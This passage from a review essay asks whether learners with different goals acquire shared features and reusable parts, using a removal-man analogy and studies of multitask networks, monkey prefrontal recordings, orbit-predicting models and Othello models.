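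The two sets of simulations don't really contradict each other, since they make different assumptions about goals. Berke and colleagues' result requires the goals to be independent. If eggs also did best at levels 1 and 2, laying them would give the creature no reason to improve its senses. They also assume that perception is inflexible, so a stick looks much the same whether someone wants to burn it or fight with it. If the creature could adjust its senses whenever it got thirsty, it could manage with two categories at a time. Researchers dispute how far human perception can do this, as the disagreements about categorical perception and feedback in the brain suggest.

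### What it costs to keep a feature

The removal man's notebook shows roughly how much space it takes to keep such features. If he uses the shortest possible code, the space he needs for each of the eight things depends on which questions he might have to answer on Tuesday.

| Questions that might come up | Groups he must distinguish | Average bits per thing |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need two people? | 2 | 1 |
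| … or a blanket? | 4 | 1.81 |
| … or is it fragile? | 6 | 2.5 |
| … or is it in a box? | 8 | 3 |

After the fourth question, he can answer any further question about weight, fragility or boxes without drawing new distinctions, because he can already tell all eight things apart. A shared set of features is most useful in this situation. But the things in a real house have far more than three features, and a question about the age of the furniture would require him to draw new distinctions again.

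Whether an extra distinction is worth keeping depends on how likely a learner is to need it and how serious a mistake would be without it. Without a note of which boxed things are fragile, the removal man would get the insurer's question wrong for a quarter of them. If each mistake costs £20 and the insurer asks on one job in ten, the missing note costs him an average of 50p per thing, so it is probably worth writing. If the insurer asks on one job in a thousand, the average falls to half a penny, and he might reasonably leave the note out.

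Limited memory favours features that suit the goal when the goal is always the same. It favours a broader set when goals depend on different features and arrive without warning. Variety alone is not enough, because a learner who knows which goal comes next can prepare for it. For example, a restaurant cook who makes breakfast every morning and dinner every evening has two different jobs but can get ready for each. Someone who has time to learn a feature after the goal arrives has less reason to learn it beforehand. But a few days' warning is no help if learning the feature takes years, as it might with telling prints from originals.

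Two learners with different jobs could therefore have good reason to learn many of the same features if they are equally unsure what they will do next. A removal man who expects to be out of work next year has more reason to learn about pictures than one who is certain of his job.

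## What do networks trained on different tasks learn in common?

A removal man who may soon lose his job has a reason to learn about pictures, but he may never do it. It is easier to check what neural networks actually learn, because researchers can train two networks on different tasks and compare their representations. Researchers have also proved, under some simplifying assumptions, when the representations must agree.

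### Recovering hidden factors from tasks

Imagine that everything in a house has a few hidden factors, such as its weight and its fragility. A network sees only photographs, and has to learn tasks whose correct answers are weighted sums of the factors. If there are n factors, z₁ to zₙ, the answer to task t is

yₜ = wₜ₁z₁ + … + wₜₙzₙ

Successor features represent goals in the same way, but here nobody tells the network what the factors are.

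Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, prove that a network can still recover the factors, in a certain sense, if it has at least n independent tasks. Tasks are independent if no task's answer is a weighted sum of the others' answers. The idea is much like solving two equations for two unknowns. If the network answers every task correctly with a linear readout, then

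Wz = Vh

where z is the list of factors, h is the network's representation, and the tables W and V contain the true weights and the readouts' weights. With n independent tasks, we can reverse W and get z = W⁻¹Vh. Each factor is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.

If the representation has exactly n numbers, and the things in the photographs vary enough, the reverse also holds. Each number is a weighted sum of the factors, so the network has recovered the factors "up to an invertible linear map". Two networks could therefore learn entirely different tasks and still hold the same information, provided that each had n independent tasks involving the same n factors. The sharing claim then holds, although the networks' features may be different mixtures of the factors.

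The proof of this result assumes the expressibility claim, that one set of factors is enough for every task, and it does not cover factors that no task uses. Most real networks also have far more than n numbers in their representations. The factors can still be read from these representations, but the rest of the representation may differ from network to network.

### Two learners with one factor in common

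For example, two networks might learn tasks that overlap only partly. One learns to predict an object's loading time (fragility plus weight) and its place in the stack (fragility minus weight, since light, fragile things go on top) for the removal man. The other learns to predict an object's appeal (value minus weight) and how soon the owner will miss it (value plus weight) for the burglar.

| Object | Fragility | Weight | Value | Loading time | Place in stack | Appeal | Soon missed |
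|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Print | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bronze statue | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 8 |
| Marble statue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If each network uses its two answers as its features, the networks have no feature in common. But weight is half the difference between loading time and place in the stack, and also half the difference between the burglar's two answers, so a linear readout can recover it from either network.

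The networks share nothing else. The removal man's network gives the painting and the print the same representation, so no readout could recover which is worth more. The burglar's network gives the bronze and marble statues the same representation. A single network trained on all four tasks would have enough information to recover all three factors.

That single network might still mix the factors together. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network can recover each factor separately if most tasks need only a few factors and training limits each readout to as few features as its task requires.

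For example, suppose a network has three features, and each readout may use only two of them. The network learns many removal tasks, each a different mixture of fragility and weight, and many burglary tasks, each a different mixture of weight and value. The two features used for removals must together contain fragility and weight and nothing else, and the two used for burglaries must contain only weight and value. Since there are only three features, the two pairs must share one, which can only be weight.

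The jobs do not yet determine the other two features. The network could use "fragility plus half the weight" instead of fragility, because the removal readouts also receive weight and can subtract it. Adding an insurer, whose premiums depend on fragility and value, would rule this out. Each pair of jobs would then share exactly one factor, so the network would have to represent each factor with its own feature.

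The theorem requires that, for every factor, the tasks that leave it out together use all the others. Before the insurer arrived, every task used weight, so this condition failed. The theorem also requires the mixtures to vary freely. If every removal task gave fragility and weight equal importance, a single feature for their sum would be enough.

So the tasks a network is trained on can determine whether fragility gets its own feature, even when the network's information stays the same. Having a separate feature makes no difference to a readout with plenty of examples to learn from. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, separate features helped when a task used only 5% of the factors, there were few examples, and the readout had to be sparse.

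The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and according to Chen and colleagues, the experiments used more than 100,000. In those experiments, the method recovered individual factors from pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer tasks because they added assumptions about which factors cause a task's target and which are effects of it. With 500 simulated tasks and 20 factors, the correlation between recovered and true factors averaged .84 to .98, depending on the set-up.

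### When the answers are only yes or no

Many tasks require only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a box weighs more than 20 kilograms. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) shows that networks can still learn the underlying quantities from such tasks if the evidence is noisy, even though each answer seems to reveal little about their exact values.

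Suppose the scales estimate weight with a standard error of 2 kilograms. Someone who is rightly 84% confident that a box weighs over 20 kilograms must have an estimate of about 22. If they are rightly 98% confident, their estimate must be about 24. With perfect scales, they would be certain in both cases, so their confidence would not distinguish a 22-kilogram box from a 24-kilogram one. When measurements are noisy, then, a learner must track how far each thing is from the boundary to report its confidence accurately. If the learner has at least as many tasks as there are factors, and the boundaries face in enough different directions, these distances determine its best estimate of every factor.

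Vafidis and colleagues tested this with networks that received a noisy, scrambled signal based on two factors and were trained to classify which side of various boundaries the factors' values fell on. They fitted a linear readout for the factors using examples from three of the four combinations of high and low values. On the fourth combination, the readout accounted for 96% of the variation, compared with 97% when fitted on all four. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors. Adding noise during training improved the results on the fourth combination but made the networks less accurate at their tasks.

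*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) likewise reports that, on synthetic data, learning several tasks with shared parameters seems to encourage separate features for separate factors. In experiments like these, researchers build the tasks from known factors, so they already know that the tasks share building blocks.

Chen and colleagues also used real data, whose true factors are unknown. They trained networks to predict 80 properties of 21,263 superconductors from their chemical formulas. Five networks learned the same tasks from the same data but started with different random parameters. The table shows how well their representations matched after the best linear adjustment, where 1 is a perfect match.

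| Numbers in the representation | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| 5 | .99 |
| 10 | .97 |
| 20 | .93 |
| 40 | .79 |
| 80 | .52 |

Chen and colleagues suggest, based on where agreement fell, that the 80 tasks contain at most 10 to 20 independent ones. Many of the properties are presumably related, so learning an additional property often adds little. The larger networks had room for features that the tasks did not determine, and these features differed between networks. Learners with the same goals can therefore have different features if they have spare capacity.

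### What image networks share

Networks that recognise photographs don't come with a list of hidden factors, so researchers compare them with one another. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined nine networks with the same architecture but different tasks. One learned to name objects, while others learned from unlabelled pictures, for example by working out how far a picture had been rotated or by solving a jigsaw puzzle made from it.

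Chen and Bonner divided the networks' activity into 43,132 dimensions and tested how well each could be predicted from the other networks' activity. Most were specific to one network and almost unpredictable from the others, but a small number appeared in nearly all of them. In the second-to-last layer, the 100 most widely shared dimensions grouped pictures into clusters such as people, animals, food and sports, while the 100 least shared had no clear order.

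This is some of the best evidence from networks for the sharing claim, because solving jigsaws and naming objects are quite different tasks. But Chen and Bonner point out that the networks were trained on the same pictures. They still found some strongly shared dimensions in a preliminary comparison of networks trained on different sets of pictures, including one of faces.

A larger comparison gives goals a more important role. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 networks using 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object that Hebart and colleagues used to study human judgements. They summarized each network with 50 dimensions and scored how well each dimension agreed with those of other networks, from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The highest score was .54. Repeated analyses of the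 same network typically agreed at .84, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the agreement that the method could detect. Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as far from complete.

Twenty-five of the networks came from Taskonomy, a project that trained one architecture on the same pictures for different visual tasks. Because only the task varied, comparing them is an unusually clean test of its effect. On average, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, followed by those trained on tasks about three-dimensional structure and then those trained on two-dimensional tasks. Across 23 of these networks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in how widely their dimensions were shared. The network trained to remove noise from pictures had the least widely shared dimensions.

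Every type of Taskonomy network had a low average score, from .05 to .12, compared with a median of .22 for the whole collection. The scores measure agreement with all the other networks, most of which came from outside Taskonomy, so a feature found in every Taskonomy network but nowhere else would get a low score. The 25 Taskonomy networks could therefore still have much in common with one another.

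Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, task or training data explains which dimensions are widely shared. They may be right, but several of their comparisons were too small to rule out a large effect. For example, among nine networks trained on the same pictures with or without captions, the type of training accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation, but with so few networks this was not statistically significant. The larger Taskonomy comparison did show a clear effect of the task.

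The dimensions that the networks share also seem to be the ones people find meaningful. Mahner and colleagues showed people the pictures that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the pictures had in common. People could make no sense of 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, and they also better predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out.

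One explanation is that people and networks have learned the same structure in the world, as the prediction claim implies. Another is that people design networks for tasks they care about and photograph things that interest them, so human goals may have influenced both the training and the test. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of networks is biased towards those suited to tasks people find useful. Networks designed to help dogs follow scents might share quite different dimensions.

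### Do more tasks leave fewer options?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One argument is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because each new task rules some out.

Suppose a learner has to group four objects: one heavy and fragile, one heavy and sturdy, one light and fragile, and one light and sturdy. There are 15 ways to group them, from putting all four together to keeping all four apart. If the learner only has to say which objects are heavy, four of these groupings work, because the two heavy objects can be together or apart, and so can the two light ones. If it also has to say which are fragile, the only grouping that works is the one that keeps all four apart.

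If the two tasks are given to different learners, each learner has four adequate groupings, but the only one they share is the one that puts each thing in its own group. A learner with memory to spare might use that grouping anyway, while one with limited memory would probably use a coarser grouping that suited its own task. So more tasks make learners converge only if the tasks lead them towards the same distinctions. A third task of identifying which things are light would change nothing, just as many of the superconductors' properties added little to the others.

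Even if only one grouping is left, one learner could describe it with "heavy" and "fragile", and another with "heavy" and "matched" (both heavy and fragile, or neither). The theorem about linear readouts avoids this problem because no weighted sum of "heavy" and "matched" gives "fragile". It therefore supports a stronger form of sharing than the counting argument does, but only because it requires simple readouts. Huh and colleagues expect agreement for a different reason, which is that large networks tend to find simple solutions.

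They also offer a mathematical argument that is closer to the prediction claim. It concerns a network that learns which observations occur together. Under their assumptions, the similarity that the network gives two observations a and b will be, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. For example, if rain appears in 20% of scenes, umbrellas in 10% and both in 8%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. A network trained on photographs and one trained on descriptions should then agree that rain and umbrellas are similar, without either having a goal that involves staying dry.

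But the proof assumes that every photograph and every description contains complete information about the scene, so that each could be worked out from the other. Real captions leave out most of the scene. Huh and colleagues found more agreement between vision and language networks when the captions were more detailed, as we would expect if missing information limits agreement.

Part of Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence is a comparison of 78 vision networks. Those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker networks varied more. The researchers measured similarity by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in two networks and checking how many were the same. The highest agreement between language and vision networks was only about .16 out of 1. If two networks each chose ten neighbours at random from a thousand pictures, the expected agreement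 would be .01, so .16 could be a real similarity that still leaves most of the structure unexplained. Huh and colleagues leave open how to interpret the score.

Huh and colleagues found that vision networks trained on captioned pictures matched language networks relatively well, but matched them less well after further training to classify pictures. The goal of classifying pictures apparently made the two kinds of network less similar. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument covers only systems that do many tasks well. A system with one special purpose may find shortcuts that are useless for anything else.

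Vafidis and colleagues think that the variety of the tasks drives convergence. Huh and colleagues would partly agree, since they point out that predicting the next word of a text amounts to learning many tasks at once. A network needs geography to finish "the capital of France is" and logic to finish a proof. This makes it hard to contrast prediction with particular goals, as the prediction claim does, because training to predict already includes something like thousands of goals.

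### Evidence against general convergence

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether networks that seem similar on one set of pictures also seem similar on another. They compared 64 vision networks on 23 sets, including everyday photographs, flowers and medical images. Pairs that were more similar on one set tended to be more similar on others, with an average correlation of .76, but the results varied a good deal.

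The type of training made more difference than the networks' architecture or size. Networks trained to match pictures with text were the most similar to one another. Those trained on unlabelled pictures were less alike, but their similarity to each other, relative to other pairs, changed least from one set of pictures to the next. It changed most for networks trained to classify pictures. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels or text may tie a network's features to particular categories, making the network less predictable on pictures that do not contain those categories.

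Comparing these networks does not fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of the training data. For example, only the networks trained with text used the largest collections of pictures, so some of the similarity among them may come from their data. The Taskonomy networks are better evidence of the task's effect because they were all trained on the same pictures.

The results also limit the claim that successful networks are all alike. On sets of closely related things, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. But on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, many pairs of networks were highly accurate but had quite different representations. A varied photograph may offer several ways to reach the right answer, so one network could recognise a boat by its hull and another mostly by the water around it.

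Mahner and colleagues cite three further challenges to the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued that the width and depth of networks can inflate similarity scores, and that mainly local similarities remain, such as which pictures are near neighbours. Kumar and colleagues (2025) argued that networks can behave alike even if their representations are very different. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that vision and language seem to come to agree only when they contain enough of the same information. These findings don't rule out shared features, but they make it less likely that all capable networks will converge simply because they get larger or better.

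### How similarity scores can mislead

Two networks can have the same information and still get a low nearest-neighbour score. Suppose both represent weight and value, but one represents weight on a scale ten times larger than value, and the other does the reverse. In the first, the painting's nearest neighbour is the print, which weighs the same. In the second, it is the bronze statue, which has the same value. A linear readout could still get exactly the same answers from either network. The mathematical results guarantee agreement only up to a linear map, so a low nearest-neighbour score would not refute them.

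A high score can also mislead, because it depends on which items researchers use in the test. If everything in a warehouse has a similar value, the removal man and the burglar may seem to see it the same way. Testing them on the painting and the print would reveal the difference.

Correlations in the world cause a related problem. If heavy things are usually valuable, a researcher could predict value fairly well from a network that represents only weight. Such correlations will affect any two networks trained on the same photographs, so the networks may agree even if neither has learned the feature the researcher has in mind. Vafidis and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out one combination of factors when they fitted the readout. For weight and value, a researcher could fit the readout without any heavy, worthless things, such as rubble, and then test it on them.

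A network does not necessarily use every feature that can be read from it. Chen and Bonner compared 20 untrained networks with random parameters and found that some dimensions appeared in all of them. In the second-to-last layer, these dimensions reflected simple properties such as broad patterns of light and dark. The networks had not learned a task, so they could not have acquired these dimensions for a purpose. The dimensions shared by trained networks were much more closely related to activity in the human visual cortex, so training clearly added something. But a trained network may also contain leftover dimensions that have no effect on its answers.

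If a researcher can read value out of the network of the removal man who never talks about prices, that supports a weak form of the sharing claim, since the information is available for a later goal. It does not show that value affects anything he currently does. To test that, the researcher would have to change the relevant activity and see whether the network's answers changed.

Another approach is to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned layer between them. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use the features from the early ones. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Lenc and Vedaldi found that this worked for a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places, even though the two had learned from different pictures. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, which suggests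 that the networks' features became more specialised closer to the output.

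## Do networks build new tasks out of parts they already have?

Having the right features does not guarantee that a learner can combine them. Suppose the removal man knows which things are heavy and which are valuable. He could work out at once what a burglar would take by combining the two, or he might have to learn the burglar's category one object at a time, as if he knew neither. The building-block claim implies that he can combine what he knows, so it needs evidence about composition as well as about shared features.

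The review *Cognitive Control* uses making coffee as an example of composition. Filling a container with water does the same job in making coffee and making tea, although the steps around it differ. If a network composes tasks in this way, the same internal part should be active in several tasks, and damaging it should impair performance on those tasks and no others. The network should also quickly learn a new task that only rearranges familiar parts.

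### One network, many tasks

Much of the evidence comes from recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one moment feeds back into their activity at the next. This lets the network retain information about an input after it has disappeared. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, each on all 20 tasks in a set modelled on animal experiments. One task requires the network to respond in the direction it is given, another requires it to respond in the opposite direction, and further versions add a delay. A separate "rule" input indicates the current task.

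After training, groups of units had specialized in steps that several tasks shared, such as reversing a direction. Switching off one group harmed performance on the tasks that included its step and left performance on others largely intact.

The networks could even perform some tasks when the researchers combined the rule inputs for other tasks. They did "opposite direction after a delay" well when given the input for "opposite direction", plus the one for "same direction after a delay", minus the one for "same direction". The same method failed for a family of tasks about whether two stimuli match.

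Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined what such groups of units do in networks trained on 15 tasks. They describe the parts as dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that carry out a particular computation. One motif is a ring of nearly stable states. The network's activity stays near wherever it is placed on the ring, like a marble in a circular groove, so its position can store a direction. The networks used the same ring for several tasks that required them to remember a direction.

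Other tasks only required the network to store which half of the circle a direction was in. For these, the network had two resting states instead of a ring, which kept the category but not the exact direction.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks used the same motif by gradually changing the rule input from one task's value to the other's and tracking the network's resting states. If the resting states moved smoothly, the tasks shared a motif. A sudden jump suggested separate motifs but could not prove it, because the resting states might have moved smoothly along another route between the two rules.

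Switching off the units for delayed responses had the expected effects. It harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the network still registered the direction almost normally but went wrong when it had to respond.

The researchers then tested whether a network could learn "opposite direction, from memory" by reusing motifs from other tasks. After the first round of training, they trained only the new task's rule input. In a network of 256 units, this leaves 256 adjustable numbers, while the 65,536 connections among the units stay fixed.

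| Tasks learned first | Relevant parts they provide | Learning the new task |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 others | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| Opposite direction on a signal; same direction from memory | Reversal and memory | About as fast |
| Same direction on a signal; same direction from memory | Memory | Slow and variable |
| None | Neither | Slow or unsuccessful |

Two well-chosen tasks were therefore about as useful as fourteen. The networks that had never practised reversal eventually learned the new task too, by producing a new pattern of activity for the reversal and reusing the old ring for memory. So a network can gain a new part even when its connections cannot change, which makes learning speed better evidence of recombination than success alone.

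### How far the sharing goes

Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times larger, without any noise, and these shared motifs too. This suggests that the smaller networks did not share motifs only because they were short of space.

The design of the tasks probably matters more. The researchers chose tasks that shared steps, and they suspect that the tasks' modular structure made the networks modular. Tasks with more unusual requirements benefited less. For example, when networks learned to judge whether two stimuli matched, they did worse if training changed only the rule input than if it changed all the connections.

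*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar limit in 20 networks trained on five tasks about choosing between offers. The networks used largely overlapping patterns of activity for four of the tasks, including choices between risky options and between bundles of goods. They used a nearly separate set of patterns for the fifth task, which presented the offers one after another, so the network had to remember the earlier one.

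The sharing is also not always visible in individual units. Yang and colleagues compared 256 network designs and found 2 to 30 groups of units, depending mostly on the function that set how strongly each unit responded to its input. Driscoll and colleagues found similar parts in networks with no obvious groups, but each part was a pattern across many units.

These experiments are better evidence that networks build new tasks from existing parts than that those parts are independent of goals. The networks had a part for reversing directions because some of their tasks required reversal. Networks trained only to respond in the same direction had to develop that part later. The parts therefore served several goals, but the networks acquired them by being trained on goal-directed tasks, not just by predicting what would happen next.

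### Monkeys that switch between tasks

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for similar sharing in two monkeys. The monkeys saw shapes that ranged in colour from red to green and in form from a "bunny" to a "tee". They answered by looking towards a corner of the screen.

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
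|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 combines the colour judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. After months of training, the monkeys answered correctly between 77% and 92% of the time, depending on the monkey and the task. The researchers recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions.

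They looked for shared subspaces, which are sets of activity patterns across many neurons. To find one for colour, they fitted a readout to distinguish red from green using activity during C2, then applied it unchanged to activity during C1. This worked in the lateral prefrontal cortex, as did fitting the readout on C1 and applying it to C2. The readout could not have been picking up the planned eye movement, because the same colour required different movements in the two tasks.

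A readout for eye movements also transferred between S1 and C1 in all five regions. During C1, colour appeared in its shared subspace about 63 milliseconds before the response appeared in the shared subspace for movement. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the strength of the later response signal. We would expect this if the brain performed C1 by connecting the part it used for colour in C2 to the part it used for movement in S1.

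Nobody told the monkeys when the task changed, so they had to work it out from their rewards. When C1 began and the monkeys had most recently judged shape in S1, the colour readout's accuracy rose from 64% to 69% as they discovered the new task. The shape readout's accuracy fell from 53% to 49% (chance is 50%). The changes are small, but they look like the reweighting in Nosofsky's model.

Tafazoli and colleagues found that the sharing of colour was weaker and slower in the visual, parietal and frontal eye-movement areas they recorded, and they found no significant sharing in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. If visual areas supplied fixed features for the prefrontal cortex to combine, we might have expected more sharing in the visual area. But the readout was for a category that the monkeys had learned, with a boundary drawn through a continuous circle of colours, so the shared part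 may itself depend a good deal on the tasks.

The experiment did not damage any of the subspaces, so it cannot show that the monkeys needed them. Tafazoli and colleagues also leave open whether sharing helps animals learn new tasks faster. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* provides a little more evidence that sharing is useful. In animals that had to remember tones, greater overlap between memory patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex went with better performance, but overlap in the posterior parietal cortex did not. The shared pattern did not appear in a passive version of the task, so it seems to depend on what the animal is doing as well as on what it hears.

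### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can perform one task extremely well without acquiring parts that would be useful for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above .9999, where 1 is perfect.

Newton's law of gravity would be an excellent building block here. According to the law, the force between a planet and its sun is

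F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows the law can predict orbits and also answer many other questions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network to predict forces, which means that they continued its training on the new task. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples.

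The network predicted the forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas did not include distance. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it has different rules of thumb for different sets of cases. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

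That comparison was not quite fair, because the network may have had no good way to learn a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, just as a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same speed, so positions alone reveal very little about it. The missing distances are harder to explain, since the network was given the positions. The five odd formulas might mean that the network used five different rules, or that its predictions were too erratic for any formula to fit well.

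The researchers found related problems in networks trained to predict moves in Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. They fine-tuned each network on many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that had learned to use the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and often give different answers for different positions. In the table, 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers are uninformative. "Untrained" networks learned the invented tasks without first learning Othello.

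| Network | Treats the same board alike: untrained → trained | Distinguishes different boards: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | .71 → .70 | .84 → .62 |
| Mamba | .30 → .68 | .93 → .73 |
| Simple recurrent network | .23 → .63 | .99 → .80 |

Learning to predict moves did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made all three networks worse at telling different boards apart. The trained networks tended to give similar answers for boards that allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

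This grouping is enough to predict the next legal move. The transformer can look back at every earlier move when it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to store the full board for later. The other two networks take in one move at a time and carry forward only an internal state, so that state must hold more about the board for them to predict later moves well. Even so, they too tended to group boards by their legal next moves when they learned the invented tasks. That grouping is less useful for a new question, such as which player has more pieces. Networks that scored better on the invented tasks also did better on such new questions.

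This is a serious problem for the prediction claim, because all these networks learned by predicting, yet what they learned was suited to the particular prediction they had to make. The problem was less severe for one kind of recurrent network in a simpler world, where an imaginary agent moved among five positions in a line. That network scored .78 and .92 on the same two measures.

### Changing how the network sees the planets

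Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the orbit network failed partly because of how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random. At first, the codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more related than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together.

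The network learned this only roughly. A linear readout recovered positions from the trained codes with an R² of .86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in those codes. A network that represents distance poorly will have trouble finding a law that depends on distance, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store positions in a more complicated way.

More data is not an easy solution. In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the readout's error was roughly

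1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the data cuts the error by a little more than half, but doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of extra data shrank as the researchers added more of it. Reducing the number to 128 helped far more.

Liu and colleagues also gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done, and to continue the path along that ellipse.

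To get something closer to Newton's account, they had to limit how far back the network could look. Suppose a planet's position on one axis was 8 a moment ago and is now 10. With no force acting on it, it would reach 12 at the next moment. If it reaches only 11.5, a force must have slowed it down. In general, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2·(present position) − (previous position) + acceleration·(Δt)²

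A network given only the last few positions cannot fit a whole ellipse, so it has to estimate the acceleration, which depends on the force. Liu and colleagues report that such networks developed representations of force.

This result supports the idea that networks can learn reusable parts, but it gives less support to the prediction claim. Both the ellipse and the force predict where the planet will go, so accurate prediction did not determine which one the network learned. The researchers led the network to the force by assuming that the near future depends only on the immediate past. That assumption is modest and applies to much of physics, but they still had to build it in. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, which gave it much more help.

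### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce exactly the same output. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture. The researchers can also draw each unit's activity as a picture to see what that unit contributes.

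Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, which produced a network that drew a skull. Researchers then used ordinary gradient training to make another network draw the same skull. The two pictures matched, but the networks' internal parts were very different.

Two networks can draw a symmetrical face in different ways. In one, a unit measures each pixel's distance from the middle of the face, and the network uses that distance to draw both eyes. Pixels three steps to the left and right of the middle get the same value, so changing how the network uses that value changes both eyes together. The other network draws each eye with separate units. Changing one of these units might widen the left eye and bend the jaw without changing the right eye.

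Kumar and colleagues call the messier arrangement a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network repeats the same idea in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate affect each other. They compare it to a program full of copied code. When they varied the networks' connections, the pictures from the evolved networks were much more likely to change in one meaningful aspect at a time. Such networks would presumably be better at reusing old parts in new pictures.

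Training a network to draw one skull does not reward the ability to draw a different one, so it gives little pressure to keep the network's parts well organized. The evolved network was also unusual in having grown from smaller networks, so new units could build on regularities that were already there. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most, and Kumar and colleagues caution that gradient training need not produce fractured networks. They suspect that optimizing for a single fixed objective is an important part of the problem.

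Driscoll's networks fit that suspicion, since they also learned by gradient training but developed shared parts when given many related tasks. However, they differed in too many other ways to settle it. The order of training may also matter. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on one task after another, using a technique that protected earlier learning, the units became less specialized than when the tasks were mixed.

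Two follow-ups look for ways to get tidier networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that tidy representations are rare among those that solve a given problem, so ordinary training is unlikely to find one by chance. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second training objective that encourages regular patterns like those found in Picbreeder networks.

### Larger models and language

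Kumar and colleagues argue against the hope that representations will improve automatically as networks grow. Larger language models perform better, but the skull example shows that networks with very different parts can perform identically. It is much harder to check whether a language model's parts are fractured, because nobody can display everything it does in one picture, as they can for a network that draws a skull.

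Vafa and colleagues cite mixed evidence from studies of language models. Berglund and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues found that language models can infer a fact from information scattered through their training and use it in later tasks, which looks like composition. But Nikankin and colleagues found that a model did mathematical tasks with a "bag of heuristics", and Yan and colleagues found that models made inconsistent predictions about the same molecule when it was described in different forms.

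The parts a model combines could also be rules of thumb. Someone who knows that prices ending in 99p are nearly whole pounds can use this to add up a shopping bill or split one between friends. The rule stops helping when the prices end in 49p, whereas ordinary addition still works. A model built from such rules could handle many new combinations of familiar cases and still fail on an unfamiliar case.

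This makes it hard to interpret a language model's success after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can already convert ounces to grams and work out a price per gram. If reinforcement learning then improves its ability to find the cheapest cheese priced by the ounce, it may have learned to connect the two skills, or it may have learned a shortcut about cheese. Testing it on coffee would help tell which. For a better test, researchers could identify the features the model used for conversion before the extra training, then disable them afterward and see whether the new skill disappears.

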